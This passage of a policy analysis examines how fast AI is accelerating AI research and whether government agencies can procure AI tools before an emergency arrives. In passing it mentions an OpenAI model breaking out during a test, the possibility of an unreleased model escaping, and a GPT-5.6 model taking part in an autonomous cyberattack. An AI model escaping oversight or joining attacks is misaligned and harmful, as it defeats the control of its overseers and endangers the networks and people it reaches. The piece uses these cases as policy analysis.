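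Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a large change. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently researchers use that power. If the growth in computing power has not sped up, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Research labor has to speed up even more, because discoveries also depend on experiments, which need computing power. If labor and experiments matter equally, the required speedup in labor is the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is consistent with this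 estimate, although people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation has AI far beyond human ability arriving within a year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a similar conclusion from METR's figures. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

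They used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's detailed model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given such fast progress in November less than a 4% chance, so the model may still be missing something important. The forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already reported that, in three months, one forecaster's date for fully automated coding had moved more than a year earlier.

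Google DeepMind's account in October was more moderate. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish. The company was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because AI could be a major help without yet raising the overall pace, for instance if it offsets research problems that are getting harder.

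The three accounts cover different subjects. METR estimated recent progress at one company, Google judged its own research process, and the AI Futures Project is predicting what comes next. Anthropic may also be ahead of Google in using AI for research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is the strongest reason not to assume that Google's experience will continue.

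If the AI Futures Project is right, the slower purchases would finish too late to matter. An agency that decided in January 2027 to buy the forecasting tool, and took three years, would have it at the start of 2030 and could get the secret version a year later.

### How much warning officials might get

A slower takeoff would give agencies more time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same advance would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, they put the pace closer to 75%, which would shorten the period to 16 months, and METR's newer evidence suggests it would be shorter still.

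Automated coding would give agencies useful warning only if officials noticed it and began buying tools straight away, which may be hard. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's CSET, reports that experts disagree about whether progress will speed up or level off, and that new data may not settle the matter. It concludes that an extreme acceleration could be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

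Warning time can run out before anyone recognizes a danger. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold on July 15, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But a similar delay after the first sign of a real danger would use up a three-month warning before anyone asked for a contract.

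Some emergencies would come with almost no warning, even if AI progress is slow overall. Thieves could steal a model overnight, or a model could break out during a test, as an OpenAI model did in July.

### How a delay becomes a gap in capability

Forethought's argument that a fixed delay can become a growing gap has a simple mathematical form:

gap = rate of progress × approval lag

The rate is the average over the period of the lag. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR's chart shows Anthropic's index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since. Take an agency that always gets models six months after their release:

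Before: 15 points a year × 0.5 years = 7.5 points

Since: 29 points a year × 0.5 years = 14.5 points

The agency's paperwork takes as long as before, but its gap has almost doubled. To get back to 7.5 points, the agency would have to cut its lag to about three months, or to about six weeks if progress doubled again. An agency could therefore shorten its lag every year and still fall further behind.

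Anthropic adapted its index from one by the research group Epoch AI, which scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 in June 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.8 in February 2025. A gap of 14.5 points is two and a half times the difference between those scores, though the two indexes may not match exactly, and a point does not represent the same gain in useful ability on every task.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the rate of acceleration is uncertain. Across METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, a six-month lag produces a gap of 8 to 22 points. Progress may also come in jumps, which would immediately put an agency waiting for approval behind. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found that the chart fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

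The approval lag also leaves out the time before a product's release. CSET notes that companies often use new models internally first. If a company did so for two months, the agency would be eight months behind the newest model in existence, and the gap would be about 19 points. This matters if the emergency begins inside the company, for example if an unreleased model escapes.

Under the most extreme forecasts, even the fastest approvals would leave agencies far behind. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If three years of progress took three months, a one-month lag would put an agency as far behind as a one-year lag does at the ordinary pace.

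### Would newer or more specialized tools make a difference?

Instead of waiting for the forecasting tool, an agency may be able to use the chatbot it already has. Duty officers could paste in each hospital's bed count and ask for a forecast. If collecting and entering one hospital's figures takes five minutes, 24 hospitals take two hours, so two people working at once could produce a new forecast every hour. Doing this around the clock would require about ten staff. This is realistic for one city, but 200 hospitals would require 17 people working at once, and a connection to the records would then be worth waiting for.

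General models are also taking over more of what specialized products do, which strengthens the case for relying on them. An agency would still need to check the chatbot's forecasts against earlier emergencies, which it could do in a quiet week. But a chatbot on the civilian network can't help with secret reports.

A model's age matters more when an agency is defending a network against a newer AI system than when it is forecasting bed shortages. Nextgov/FCW pointed out that the GPT-5.6 models reached agencies only weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack. The model in the attack was running with loosened safeguards, so even an agency with the same model might have had a version that refused some of the same work.

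Agencies can still install fixes for flaws that others have found using newer models, if the attacker did not find them first. But those fixes do not help an agency track an unfamiliar AI system through the agency's network.

When an emergency lasts only days, good AI tools may change little because handling information is often a small part of the work. Suppose a response takes 72 hours, of which staff spend six compiling reports and 66 moving patients and restoring computers. Even a tool that compiled the reports instantly would shorten the response by at most six hours, or about 8%. Gaining those hours at the start could save lives, but ambulances and spare equipment might save more. The exception is an attack that moves faster than people can respond, where an automated defense already in place can prevent most of the damage.

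### The assumptions that decide the result

With three months of warning, whether the civilian forecasting tool arrives in time depends on how long the ATO takes. The low estimate of 12.5 weeks assumes a four-week ATO and leaves half a week to spare, so a five-week ATO would make the tool late. Without published figures, nobody can say which is more realistic, and the new reports to Congress on ATO times will cover only the Pentagon.

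With 18 months of warning, the time it takes to sign a contract matters most. An agency that needs two years to sign one will not have the AI in time, even if every security review takes a day. On a secret network, meeting the deadline also depends on whether cleared engineers are available from the start.

All the estimates also assume that people work at roughly today's speed. AI could write security documents, build connections to old databases and test new models, so the same progress that shortens the warning could also shorten these steps. But the total wait would fall only if AI sped up the longest sequence of steps. If an AI agent built the hospital connection in one week instead of four, the ordinary low estimate would remain 12.5 weeks, because the agency would still be waiting for certification. With a certified product and emergency powers, the same agent would cut the wait from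 about five weeks to two. AI could do little about a budget that Congress has not passed or an official who is unwilling to sign.
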